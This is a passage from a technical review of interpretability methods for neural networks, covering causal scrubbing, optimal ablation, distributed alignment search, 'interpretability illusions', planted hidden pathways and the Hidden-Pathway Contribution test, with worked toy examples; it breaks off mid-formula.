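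Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses are balanced. Two partial hypotheses preserved 88% and 84% of the performance, and a more complete one preserved 72%. The last test combined activations from as many as 51 inputs in a single run, so the combination may have been unnatural even though each activation was natural. Under this approach, a performance drop caused by an incoherent mixture counts against the hypothesis, because a complete hypothesis should specify which activations have to agree.

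In the French example, causal scrubbing can show which coordinate the later layer reads by replacing the other coordinate with values from random runs. These replacements create the states (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are off the activation distribution. The method can't show whether a coordinate detects French or accents, because any two inputs that match in language also match in accents. Redwood Research acknowledges that causal scrubbing cannot distinguish features that are perfectly correlated in the data.

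Borrowed values can also feed false information to later layers. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of damage from ablation, or disabling a component to see how much worse the network performs. Deletion removes information the network needs, while spoofing inserts false information, so that later layers respond as if to a different input or to an incoherent mixture. A measure of the component's importance should count only deletion.

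Their solution is to replace the component's value with the constant that does the least damage on average:

a* = argminₐ E[L(M(x, a), M(x))]

M(x) is the network's normal output on input x, M(x, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L measures the difference between them. The constant a* does the least damage, as measured by average L. No replacement that ignores the input can do less, because the damage from a random replacement is an average of the damage from individual constants.

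For example, suppose a component is −1 on half the inputs and 1 on the other half, the network's output copies it, and L is the squared difference. Replacing the value with one from a random run gives an error of 0 or 4, averaging 2. Replacing it with 0 always gives an error of 1, so the random value adds an average error of 1 through spoofing.

In the example, though, the best constant is a value the component never takes. Optimal ablation reduces the harm from unnatural states but still produces them. Redwood Research prefers random values partly because they preserve the component's usual variation, which any constant removes.

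Li and Janson compared ways of replacing a component's output in GPT-2 small, using a task in which the model has to complete a sentence with the correct person's name. For the median component, replacing the output with the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zeros, 17.7% as much as using values from random runs, and 33.0% as much as using the component's average. They argue that most of the importance measured by the usual methods was spoofing, meaning damage caused by the inserted values themselves rather than by the loss of the component's information.

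A well-chosen source run also reduces spoofing. For the name task, the replacement can come from a prompt with the same wording but different names, so it conflicts with the context only about the names. Optimal ablation ranked components in nearly the same order as this method, with a rank correlation of 0.907. These counterfactual inputs are harder to construct for behaviours that don't fit a template, and the replacement can still carry information about the original input. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes both counterfactual inputs and optimal constants.

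### Training swaps to land among natural activations

The usual DAS objective looks only at the network's output, so it does nothing to discourage unnatural states. Grant and colleagues add a penalty called the counterfactual latent loss. If a swap should produce a state with particular values for each variable, they average natural activations that have those values. The penalty is

½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½cos(ĥ, h_CL)

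where ĥ is the activation after the swap and h_CL is the average. It is lowest when the two coincide. In the seven-billion-parameter model, a small weight on this penalty reduced divergence without reducing the accuracy of the swaps.

They also tested a version of the penalty that applies only to the subspaces DAS identifies. The data were synthetic, with ten classes on a two-by-five grid and 16 extra dimensions of noise. With the ordinary objective, the Earth Mover's Distance along the two meaningful dimensions was 0.032 and the interchange intervention accuracy was 0.997. With only the penalty, the distance fell to 0.007 and the accuracy was 0.9988. Many subspaces can pass the behavioural test about equally well, and the penalty selects one with more natural swaps.

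Lower divergence also correlated with better transfer. In another synthetic test, Grant and colleagues trained on closely spaced classes and tested on widely spaced ones, and vice versa. Over 30 training runs, divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on the new classes (R² = 0.73). But the effect was small. With a slope of −0.34, reducing divergence by 0.025, as in the first test, predicts an accuracy gain of less than one percentage point. The runs also used different training objectives, so the regression can't separate the effect of divergence from other effects of the objective.

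The penalty's main limitation is that it needs natural examples of the combination it aims for. The language model's dataset contained few, so Grant and colleagues generated a suitable text for every swap. In the French example, no reference input produces (1, 0), so there is nothing to average. The penalty can make a test more natural when some input separates the variables, but it can't replace an off-distribution test when no input does.

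### The same dispute about input features

Researchers who explain predictions from input features have argued about this choice for years. They usually use the Shapley value, a method from game theory that divides a prediction among the features. It adds the features in every possible order and credits each with its average effect on the model's expected output. Researchers disagree about how to fill in the features that haven't been added yet. The interventional version draws them from the data without regard to the features already added, which can create impossible combinations. The observational version draws them only from cases that match the features already added.

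*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) illustrates the difference between the interventional and observational versions with a model that outputs x₁ and ignores x₂. Suppose the two features are always equal, are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and we want to explain the output for (1, 1). The expected output is ½ before either feature is known and 1 once both are known, so the features share a credit of ½. The interventional version gives all of it to x₁. In the observational version, knowing either feature determines the other, so whichever comes first gets the full ½, and averaging over the two orders gives each feature ¼.

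Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right version depends on the question. They trained a model to predict deaths from four features that didn't include body mass index. The observational version still gave body mass index some credit because it is correlated with features the model does use. Crediting an unused feature would be poor advice for a rejected loan applicant, who needs to know what would change the model's decision. In tests on loan data, changing the features that the interventional version ranked highest reduced the predicted risk of default much more than changing those that the observational version ranked highest.

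The observational version did better at finding the causes of the outcome itself. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, then fitted a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. The observational version recovered more of those 40 genes because it spread credit over each group.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, make a stronger case for staying on the data. They trained a network to predict income, then modified it to suppress its dependence on sex. The two networks made the same predictions for 98.5% of the data, but the interventional Shapley value for sex fell to zero in the modified one. That value correctly indicates that the modified network doesn't use the entry for sex, but it is misleading about whether information about sex still affects the predictions, since the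 network can recover that information from other features.

In their other example, an outlier detector received 20 features that normally agree. In each outlier, the first five disagreed with the rest, so a correct explanation should give those five the most credit. Interventional explanations failed to do so in a quarter of cases with minimal noise and in two-thirds at the highest noise level, because mixing features from different examples created new outliers. Observational explanations made far fewer errors.

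*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review, still recommends the interventional version for discovering mechanisms and the observational version for measuring predictive importance. The same distinction applies to activations. A probe can detect a property the network never uses, much as the observational version credits body mass index. Patching can test whether the network uses the property, but the patch itself can create an abnormality that the network responds to.

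### Natural and unnatural patterns in the brain

Neuroscience offers evidence that natural patterns of activity reflect real constraints. In *Neural constraints on learning*, Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014) trained two monkeys to move a cursor with activity from 85 to 91 neural units in the motor cortex. The units tended to vary together, and ten dimensions captured most of this shared variation. The researchers then changed how the activity controlled the cursor. Some new mappings worked with patterns inside the ten-dimensional space, while others required patterns outside it.

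Within a session, the monkeys learned the inside mappings much better than the outside ones. The difference was significant for both the first monkey (28 inside and 39 outside sessions, P < 10⁻⁶) and the second (14 and 15, P < 10⁻³). Differences in initial difficulty or in how much individual units had to change didn't explain the result.

This is good evidence that the natural patterns are more than a convenient summary of the data. However, the experiment tested which patterns an animal can learn to produce, whereas an interpretability researcher writes a state directly into the network. The result supports describing a network's normal operation in terms of natural activations, but it gives little reason to exclude other states from experiments.

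In *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code*, Jazayeri and Afraz (2017) compare a researcher who intervenes directly on the brain to a Martian who studies a clock and can move each of its atoms. The Martian would learn more by turning whole cogwheels, which keeps the atoms of each wheel in their usual relative positions. But turning one cogwheel still puts it out of step with the others. Likewise, a perturbation that is natural for one group of neurons breaks that group's usual correlations with the rest of the brain.

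Patching has the same problem, because it combines a natural activation from another run with activations from the original text. Requiring the whole network's state to be natural would therefore rule out every intervention except changing the input, so any workable requirement has to specify which part of the network it covers.

Jazayeri and Afraz also write that if an unnatural perturbation changes behaviour selectively and as predicted, its unnatural part may have been irrelevant, although it could also have engaged some other pathway. If behaviour does not change, the result is hard to interpret. In mice, for example, silencing the premotor cortex on one side of the brain left movement preparation intact, apparently because the other side compensated. Silencing both sides disrupted preparation.

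Jazayeri and Afraz's last example is an experiment that stimulated single cone cells in the human eye. People saw a wide range of colours, including some they had never seen before. Scientists who already knew that colour vision depends on three types of cone could learn from this, but anyone starting with such experiments might have missed that principle. Jazayeri and Afraz conclude that unnatural perturbations are most useful in systems that researchers already understand well. Few parts of a language model are understood that well.

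## Can an intervention give the right answer through a mechanism the network never uses?

Researchers usually judge a causal test by the network's output. If patching a direction from a French text into an English one makes the model reply in French, they conclude that the direction carries the language, though the patch could have activated a mechanism that is inactive on ordinary inputs. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al.) shows how this "interpretability illusion" can arise in a network with three hidden units.

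### An illusion in three units

The network multiplies a number x by the weights (1, 0, 1) to get its hidden values, and combines them with the weights (0, 2, 1) to get its output:

h = (x, 0, x) and y = 2h₂ + h₃ = x

The network copies its input to its output using only the third unit. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is causally disconnected. The second unit would affect the output, but it is always 0, so it is dormant.

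The inputs 1 and 3 give the states (1, 0, 1) and (3, 0, 3). Patching h₃ from the second run into the first gives (1, 0, 3) and an output of 3, as expected. Now patch along

v = (1, 1, 0)/√2

which combines the two units that do nothing. The two states have components of 0.71 and 2.12 along v, so the patch adds 1.41v, or (1, 1, 0). The new state is (2, 1, 1), and the output is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. This is the same answer, although h₃ hasn't changed. The difference between the two runs came from h₁, and the patch turned half of it into a change in h₂. Patching h₁ or h₂ alone would have left the output at 1.

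An equal mixture of the two units gives the largest effect. If v makes an angle a with the disconnected direction, the dormant unit moves by cos a · sin a times the difference in h₁. That product is largest at 45°, where it is ½.

The faithful patch produces a state further from the natural states than the illusory patch does. Natural states all lie on the line (x, 0, x). Patching h₃, the faithful intervention, gives (1, 0, 3), which is 1.41 from the nearest point on that line, while the illusory patch gives (2, 1, 1), which is 1.22 away. Patching along (1, 0, 1)/√2, the direction in which natural states differ, gives (3, 0, 3), which is on the line.

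*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) tries to avoid the illusion by looking for subspaces that are as independent of each other as possible, instead of those with the largest patching effect. Combining values from different runs should then not produce unnatural states. In the three-unit network, this rule would exclude v, but also h₃, because h₃ always equals h₁.

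### The same pattern in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in GPT-2 small, using unfinished sentences. For example, Mary and John visit a shop, and John hands some milk to someone. The model should fill in "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Wang and colleagues (2023) had already traced how it does this. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about which name came first into the residual stream at the last token, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use that signal to copy the right name. The MLP in layer 8 sits between these two groups but seemed to contribute very little.

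They used DAS to find a direction in that MLP's neurons that would carry the order of the names. They patched it between sentences with the names in opposite orders, which should make the model output "John". They measured success by how much the patch reduced the logit difference, which is the difference between the model's scores for the two names. A reduction of more than 100% means that the wrong name scores higher on average.

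An MLP's neurons affect the rest of the network only through a matrix of output weights. In GPT-2 small, this matrix turns 3,072 neuron values into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect at all. These dimensions form the matrix's null-space, and the dimensions perpendicular to it form its row space. Any direction is the sum of a part in each:

v = v_null + v_row

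This suggests two checks. The first is to patch along v_row alone, because a faithful direction should keep most of its effect without the disconnected part. The second is to compare how far the natural activations spread along each part. A dormant v_row should separate the two kinds of sentence much less than v_null does. Makelov and colleagues also patched the entire MLP activation, and ran similar tests on a direction that DAS had found in the residual stream after layer 8:

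| What they patched | Cut in logit difference | Answers switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction, row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP direction, null-space part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual direction, row-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching along the MLP direction removed almost half of the logit difference, but patching the whole MLP slightly increased the model's confidence in the right name. Most of the direction's effect disappeared without its null-space part. The direction's two parts had lengths of 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mixture expected from the three-unit example. Natural activations varied more along the null-space part. The test sentences used new names, objects, places and wording, so the direction's effect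 wasn't limited to its training examples.

The residual direction passed the same checks. The residual stream has no null-space in this sense, because for every direction, some later component can respond to it. The "row space" here is therefore the 192 dimensions that three of the name-copying heads respond to. The residual direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that shifts those heads' attention most strongly. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream because a signal can't bypass a patch there, whereas it can bypass an MLP.

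Their most persuasive experiment used an MLP with random weights. They trained a direction on its neurons, patched along that direction, and added the resulting change in its output to the real MLP's output. This reduced the logit difference even more than patching the original MLP direction had. A random MLP can't have learned anything about names, so the effect must depend mainly on where the MLP is in the network.

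They expect the same thing wherever an MLP sits between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The MLP receives the signal too, so some combinations of its neurons will vary with it, probably including one in the null-space of the MLP's output matrix. That matrix can write in any direction of the residual stream, so some other combination can reproduce the signal, and an optimiser only has to add the two combinations together.

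### Is it really an illusion?

Wu and colleagues, who include several developers of DAS, replied that the row-space check can reject a good direction. Their example is the third unit of the small network, whose direction is (0, 0, 1). The row-space part of this direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with it changes the output from 1 to only 1.4, a fifth of the expected effect.

That number depends on the vector's length. The patching formula requires a direction of length one, but (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of 0.45. With the vector rescaled to length one, the patch gives (1, 0.8, 1.4) and an output of 3, which restores the full effect. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger, but in this example it removes the loss.

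Even with the correction, the check doesn't distinguish the illusory direction from h₃ in this network. The network has a single output, so its row space is a line, and the illusory direction has the same rescaled row-space part as h₃ and also passes. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as h₃. The check is more useful in GPT-2, where the row space has 768 dimensions and two directions can have very different row-space parts.

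Their broader argument is stronger. The directions in which inputs make activations vary need not match the directions the next layer responds to, so a direction that follows the natural variation will usually have some null-space component. Finding such a component isn't by itself evidence of a mistake; we also need to know how much of the effect depends on it.

They also question whether the network has only one correct description. Rotating the coordinates of its first two units by 45° gives

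y = x − x + x

with one term from each unit. Patching the first unit from 3 into 1 gives 3 − 1 + 1 = 3. In these coordinates, the "illusory" direction is simply a unit that carries x, and the second unit normally cancels it. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the small network. They give another rotation in which v becomes the only working unit and the other two are disconnected and dormant. In that version, the original h₃ is itself a mixture of a disconnected unit and a dormant one, so the two directions have swapped roles.

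In GPT-2, a similar rotation would have to mix MLP neurons with the residual stream that bypasses them. Makelov and colleagues think this would give a worse explanation, because attention heads and MLPs seem to have different functions. They also doubt that strong signals often cancel almost exactly inside an MLP, although researchers have found whole attention heads that partly oppose each other. The random MLP supports their view, since there is little reason to expect a random layer to contain a meaningful pair of opposing signals.

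Wu and colleagues also find the experimental evidence weak. The MLP direction switched the answer in only 4.2% of cases, while GPT-2 solves the task 91.6% of the time. They interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. They add that the logit difference can exaggerate tiny effects. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the behaviour hardly changes.

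Unlike in that example, GPT-2 starts with an average logit difference of about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 for the right name. Removing 46.7% of that difference leaves odds of roughly 6 to 1. This rarely changes the answer, but it is a large effect for one direction in one component, because several components normally carry the signal together.

Wu and colleagues' criticism of a second experiment is more damaging. Makelov and colleagues also trained directions that made GPT-2 XL, a larger model, complete a sentence about one landmark with the location of another. They trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may only return the other run's answer. The experiment shows that a patch can force an output, but it isn't a fair test of DAS, which people normally train on many examples and test on new ones.

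The two groups agree on more than the word "illusion" suggests. When Wu and colleagues ran DAS on the same task, they found accuracies of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, and concluded that the MLP has hardly any information about the order of the names. The groups still disagree about how to describe a direction in the MLP that can nevertheless influence the answer. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case as "evidence of latent causal structure". *Whose Effect Is It?*, which compares learned directions with whole-state patches, leaves the question open. But calling the structure latent means accepting that the network doesn't normally use it, which is enough to undermine a claim that the MLP carries the signal on ordinary sentences.

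### When leaving the distribution does no harm

An unnatural state doesn't always mislead. Grant and colleagues define a behavioural null-space for any part of a network, such as all the layers after a given point. If ψ is the function that this part computes and X is a set of activations, the behavioural null-space is

N(ψ, X) = {v : ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X}

It contains every change that, when applied to any activation in X, leaves the part's output the same. For a single weight matrix, it is the ordinary null-space.

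Patching h₃ in the three-unit network gave (1, 0, 3), which no input produces. It differs from the natural state (3, 0, 3) only in h₁, so the difference is in the null-space, and the patch is harmless to the claim that h₃ controls the output. However, the illusory state (2, 1, 1) also differs from (3, 0, 3) by a vector in the null-space, since

2 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 0

By this test, both states are equivalent to the natural one, but the network arrives at 3 differently. In the natural state, the full 3 comes from h₃, while in the illusory state 2 comes from h₂ and 1 from h₃. Grant and colleagues state that a change in the null-space can still invalidate claims about the individual steps of a calculation. A change can also alter intermediate layers and cancel out only at the end.

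Some harmless changes are outside the null-space. Suppose later layers use only the sign of an activation's second coordinate, and the natural states include (1, 1) and (3, 3). Copying the second coordinate of (1, 1) into (3, 3) gives (3, 1), which is a new combination, but the sign is still positive and the behaviour is the same. The same change, (0, −2), would turn (1, 1) into (1, −1) and reverse the sign, so it isn't in the null-space for both states. The patch is harmless for the claim that the network uses the sign of this coordinate, but it would be a poor basis for claims about how the two coordinates normally vary together.

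### A difference in means that opens a hidden pathway

Grant and colleagues call a departure pernicious when it undermines the claim the researcher wants to make. One cause is a hidden pathway, which is a unit, direction or circuit, such as the dormant unit h₂, that is inactive on natural activations but affects the output under an intervention. A hidden pathway doesn't require an optimiser, and Grant and colleagues' main example uses an ordinary difference in means.

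An activation with four coordinates feeds three units:

u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network adds them up and outputs "class A" if the total is positive. Each class has two natural states. The average is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for class A and (0, 0, 1, 0.5) for class B, so the vector for steering from B to A is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| State | Activation | u₁, u₂, u₃ | Total |
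|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Class B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Class B, case 1, after steering | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, case 2, after steering | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of class A | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

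Steering changes the answer to class A in both cases. In case 1, the whole effect comes from u₃, which is zero for every natural state of either class. The vector has therefore done something the network never does on these inputs, though someone who looked only at the output would think it had reproduced the network's normal way of recognising class A.

Grant and colleagues' conclusion that the vector works only by activating this hidden pathway holds in case 1 but not in case 2, where the effect comes from u₁, the same unit that detects one of the natural class-A states. Case 2 still involves an unfamiliar combination of coordinates. The unit is active only because the fourth coordinate is still 0.5, left over from class B, and that coordinate is zero in every natural class-A state.

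### Does projection expose the problem?

Grant and colleagues suggest moving the steered state to the nearest point in the convex hull of class A. They argue that if the answer then changes back, as it does in their example, the original effect came from leaving the natural region.

The hull here is the line segment between the two class-A states, made up of the points (t, 1 − t, 1, 0) for t between 0 and 1. Both steered states have 0.5 in each of their first two coordinates, so both project to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of class A. But this average has a total of 0, so the network doesn't classify it as class A. Projection therefore cancels the effect in both case 1 and case 2, and doesn't distinguish the hidden pathway from the familiar unit.

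u₁ is active when t is above 0.5 and u₂ is active when t is below 0.5, so every point on the segment counts as class A except the average, at t = 0.5. Both steered states happen to land there. A small change in the example would give a positive total after projection, even for the state that originally relied on u₃.

If an intervention fails after projection, the original effect may have relied on a hidden pathway, the projected point may not behave like its class, or both. The second problem can arise because a network with nonlinear units can respond to an average of natural states quite differently from how it responds to the states being averaged. At a minimum, the researcher has to check how the network classifies the projected point's natural neighbours.

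Grant and colleagues also suggest recording which units become active under an intervention but never on natural inputs. This does separate the two cases, since it flags u₃ and not u₁. It still wouldn't catch every misleading intervention, as another of their examples shows. A network decides by the sign of

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

and h₁ always equals h₂ on natural inputs, so only h₃ and h₄ influence the decision. The state (1, 1, 1, 1) gives y = 1, and (3, 3, −1, −1) gives y = −1. Copying only h₂ from the second state into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1), and y falls to −1, as if h₂ carried the decision.

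Every unit in this example is active on natural inputs, and 3 is a natural value for h₂. The dormant part is the difference h₁ − h₂, which is zero until the patch breaks the balance. This is the illusion Makelov and colleagues described, except that the misleading direction is a single neuron. Using neurons instead of learned directions therefore doesn't rule out the illusion. Grant and colleagues think such exact balance is unlikely in trained networks. How often real interventions use hidden pathways is an empirical question. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* approaches it by planting such pathways in language models.

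### Effects that appear only in another context

An intervention can also work in every context a researcher tests, with no apparent unwanted effects, but change the network's behaviour in others. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change.

They extend the four-coordinate example to three classes. A new number c represents the context, and the network chooses the class with the highest score, with ties going to the earlier letter:

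A = u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃

B = 0.25

C = u₃ + c − 1

In the steered state from case 1, only u₃ is active, at 0.5. The scores for A and B are both 0.25, and the score for C is c − 0.5. If c is 0, the network answers A, so the intervention appears to have worked. If c is 0.9, the score for C is 0.4 and the network answers C. Without steering, the score for C would be −0.1 and the network would answer B. Natural class-A states would still give A.

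The hidden pathway has made the network more sensitive to a context that normally wouldn't matter. No one can test every possible context, so Grant and colleagues recommend reporting any departure from natural activations outside the null-space and testing interventions in varied contexts. Testing in varied contexts is especially relevant to steering, because a vector tested on short questions may behave differently in a long conversation.

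### Whether it matters depends on the claim

When the context is 0, adding this vector makes the network answer A in both steered states, whichever unit produces the answer. In case 1, however, the network does not normally recognise class A through the units that the vector activates. The intervention there shows that the vector can control the answer, but inferring the network's normal mechanism from it would be wrong.

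The same distinction explains why Hase and colleagues (2023) could edit facts in layers that don't seem to store them. They used ROME, which changes a fact in a language model, such as the city where a landmark stands, by making a small change to one MLP's output weights. Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, an intervention along a single direction closely approximates a ROME edit. When they removed the null-space part of that direction, the intervention achieved less than 0.1% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability. So an edit can create its own pathway in a layer that played no part in recalling the fact.

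Someone who wants to correct an outdated fact may not mind if the edit works through a new pathway, since an edit is supposed to change the model. But the edit's success is poor evidence that the fact was stored in the edited layer. It also shows control only in the contexts someone has tested, because a new pathway may respond to other prompts in ways that the original mechanism did not.

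## Does distance from natural activations reveal a misleading intervention?

Researchers can't be certain whether a successful intervention in an ordinary language model used a hidden pathway, so it is hard to test any warning sign that it did. Liu and Chen therefore planted hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways stay inactive on every benchmark prompt and don't change the models' answers to those prompts. Because Liu and Chen had built the pathways, they knew which of their about 1.4 million interventions depended on them.

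The models had to choose a pronoun of the right gender in one task and a verb that agrees with its subject in the other. An intervention succeeded if it switched the model to the other answer.

### Four kinds of planted pathway

A silent pathway uses neurons that are inactive on every benchmark prompt. A hijacking pathway uses neurons that ordinary prompts do activate, but drives them beyond their usual values. A distributed pathway spreads the change in activation over several neurons. All three move at least one neuron outside its natural range, so a test of individual neurons could detect them. An in-range pathway is harder to detect because every neuron stays within its natural range and only the combination of values is new.

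### Misleading successes lie closer to natural activations

Liu and Chen measured how far each edited activation was from natural ones, using the nearest-neighbour and local principal component distances described earlier. They scored each distance by its AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen successful edit that depended on a planted pathway is further from natural activations than a randomly chosen one that didn't. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

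On the gender task, both distances scored between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model and for every kind of pathway. A score of 0.21 means the misleading success was the closer of the two in 79% of pairs. On verb agreement, scores were similar in GPT-2 and Qwen (0.20 to 0.47) and near chance in the Pythia models. Discarding the most distant interventions would therefore tend to keep the misleading ones. Mahalanobis distance did better in some settings but not reliably, and another measure that Grant and colleagues used ranged from 0.23 to 0.87.

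Liu and Chen suggest that a hidden pathway can let a small, normal-looking edit change the decision, while a genuine success often needs a larger edit. For example, suppose the answer switches when the evidence for it reaches 1. An edit of length d supplies d through the normal mechanism and another d through the hidden pathway, so every edit of length at least 0.5 succeeds. Those shorter than 1 succeed only because of the hidden pathway, while the rest would succeed without it. Every misleading success is therefore closer to the natural activations than every sound one, and using greater distance to flag misleading successes gives an AUROC of 0.

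Distance looks more useful when failed interventions are included. The same two distances then score 0.53 to 0.84 at identifying interventions in which a planted pathway supplies most of the evidence for the answer. They probably score higher because many failed interventions are too small to activate anything. But a failed intervention is unlikely to persuade anyone that they have found a mechanism, so the scores among successful interventions matter more.

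### Clamping later neurons

Liu and Chen's own test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), measures how much of an intervention's effect depends on pushing later MLP neurons outside their normal ranges. They first run the model on the benchmark prompts and record each later neuron's range separately for each answer. They then intervene and record the margin, which is the winning answer's lead in logits. Next, they repeat the intervention while clamping the later neurons to their ranges for that answer, so a neuron that normally reaches 2 can't rise to 5. The HPC score is the loss in margin divided by the median margin on ordinary prompts. A score above 1 means that out-of-range neurons supplied more than a typical margin. The test doesn't require knowing where a pathway is.

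We can try this on the four-coordinate example from earlier, where projection onto the convex hull failed to separate the two steered states. In case 1, all of the 0.5 total came from u₃. That unit is 0 in both natural class-A states, so clamping sets it to 0 and the total falls to 0. In case 2, the total came from u₁ = 0.25, which is a natural value for class A, so clamping changes nothing. The natural totals are 0.25 and 0.5, with a median of 0.375, so the HPC score is 1.33 in case 1 and 0 in case 2.

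Among successful interventions in the language models, HPC had an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 for silent, hijacking and distributed pathways. A simpler version that only silences normally inactive neurons scored 0.51 to 0.77 on hijacking and distributed pathways. Liu and Chen also measured the distance from natural activations in later layers instead of at the edit. This scored 0.57 to 0.94 on the same three kinds of pathway as HPC, so measuring further downstream helps, but less than testing whether the unusual activity affects the decision.

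Clamping often fails on in-range pathways. Suppose two later neurons are always equal on natural inputs, with values between 0 and 1, and a pathway responds to their difference. An intervention that sets them to 1 and 0 activates the pathway, but both values are in range, so clamping leaves them alone. Projecting the pair onto the line of natural states gives 0.5 and 0.5, which removes the difference. Liu and Chen therefore also tried replacing the later activations with their projections onto a flat patch fitted to nearby natural ones. The table shows AUROCs among successes on the gender task:

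| Model | Planted pathway | Distance at the edit (local components) | HPC with clamping | HPC with local projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | Hijacking | 0.35 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | In-range | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Hijacking | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Pythia 6.9B | In-range | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hijacking | 0.26 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | In-range | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

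Projection helped in the Pythia models, but no test reliably beat chance on in-range pathways in Qwen's gender task. Only 6 of the 24 settings there had enough misleading successes to score. Liu and Chen regard in-range pathways as the open problem.

The scores for any single setting are also somewhat unstable. When Liu and Chen reran one GPT-2 setting on a different graphics card, the number of misleading successes fell from 246 to 66 and HPC's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.76.

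### Optimisation favours hidden pathways

Liu and Chen ran DAS on models with planted silent, hijacking or distributed pathways. On the gender task, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes got most of their margin from the planted pathway. On verb agreement, where the models' own signal is stronger, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but larger in the bigger models, reaching 47% to 76% in Qwen. For in-range pathways, the share on the gender task was only 6% to 25%.

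Liu and Chen also prevented DAS from using the 32 highest-variance directions and the direction it had found in the unmodified model. This removed most of the genuine signal. In GPT-2, DAS still succeeded on 12% to 26% of the gender examples with the three kinds of planted pathway that clamping can detect, and every success relied mainly on a planted pathway. A high success rate in a restricted search is therefore poor evidence that the network uses the direction.

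A penalty during training can help. Grant and colleagues penalise the distance between the edited activation and natural ones. Liu and Chen instead penalise MLP activations in later layers for moving away from the subspace that natural activations occupy when the model gives the intended answer. In GPT-2, on the gender task, Liu and Chen's penalty reduced the share of DAS successes that relied mainly on a detectable pathway from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%.

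So DAS could reach the answer through the model's own mechanism but had been using an easier route. When Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the genuine signal, the penalty reduced how often it succeeded, but 92% to 100% of the remaining successes still relied on planted pathways. They have tested the penalty only in GPT-2.

### Do ordinary models have such pathways?

Planted pathways can show what a test can detect, but not how common hidden pathways are. Liu and Chen therefore ran HPC on the four models without planted pathways and added the task of completing a sentence with the right name. At most 0.8% of the successes from whole-activation patches, differences in means and unrestricted DAS had HPC scores above 1. Distance at the edit was almost unrelated to the scores.

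Restricted DAS gave a different result in Qwen2.5-7B. With only the top one or four principal components excluded, about 30% of its successes on verb agreement scored above 1 (49 of 154 and 47 of 155). All of these came from edits at the last token in layer 20 and involved normally active neurons taking values outside their natural ranges. Liu and Chen call them candidates for a wrong mechanism because they can't confirm the cause without a planted pathway. But successes with restricted DAS aren't always suspicious. In Pythia 6.9B, with one component excluded, it succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples, and none of its 2,232 successes scored above 1. The genuine signal in that model may extend beyond the excluded direction.

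The low rates for standard interventions are reassuring only about pathways that HPC can detect. In tests with planted pathways, a score above 1 identified 80% to 94% of misleading successes when a neuron left its range, but at most 2.6% when the pathway stayed in range. HPC also clamps only MLP neurons at the last token, so it could miss a pathway that runs through attention or another position. It can also wrongly flag an intervention if later layers compensate for the clamping, because the lost margin then no longer matches what the out-of-range neurons contributed.

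### Comparing a direction with the whole activation

*Whose Effect Is It?* checks a learned direction without measuring distances or ranges. It compares patching along the direction with whole-state patching, which copies the entire activation at the same place from the source run. Whole-state patching involves no training, so its effect shows what the network itself passes on from that place. If patching along the direction changes the output more than whole-state patching does, the paper calls the direction's effect inflated.

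It seems odd that a part could do more than the whole. Suppose two activations differ by Δ = (1, 0), and the output increases by 1 for each unit of either coordinate, so its sensitivity is w = (1, 1). Whole-state patching changes the output by w·Δ = 1. Patching along a direction d of length one changes it by

(w·d)(d·Δ)

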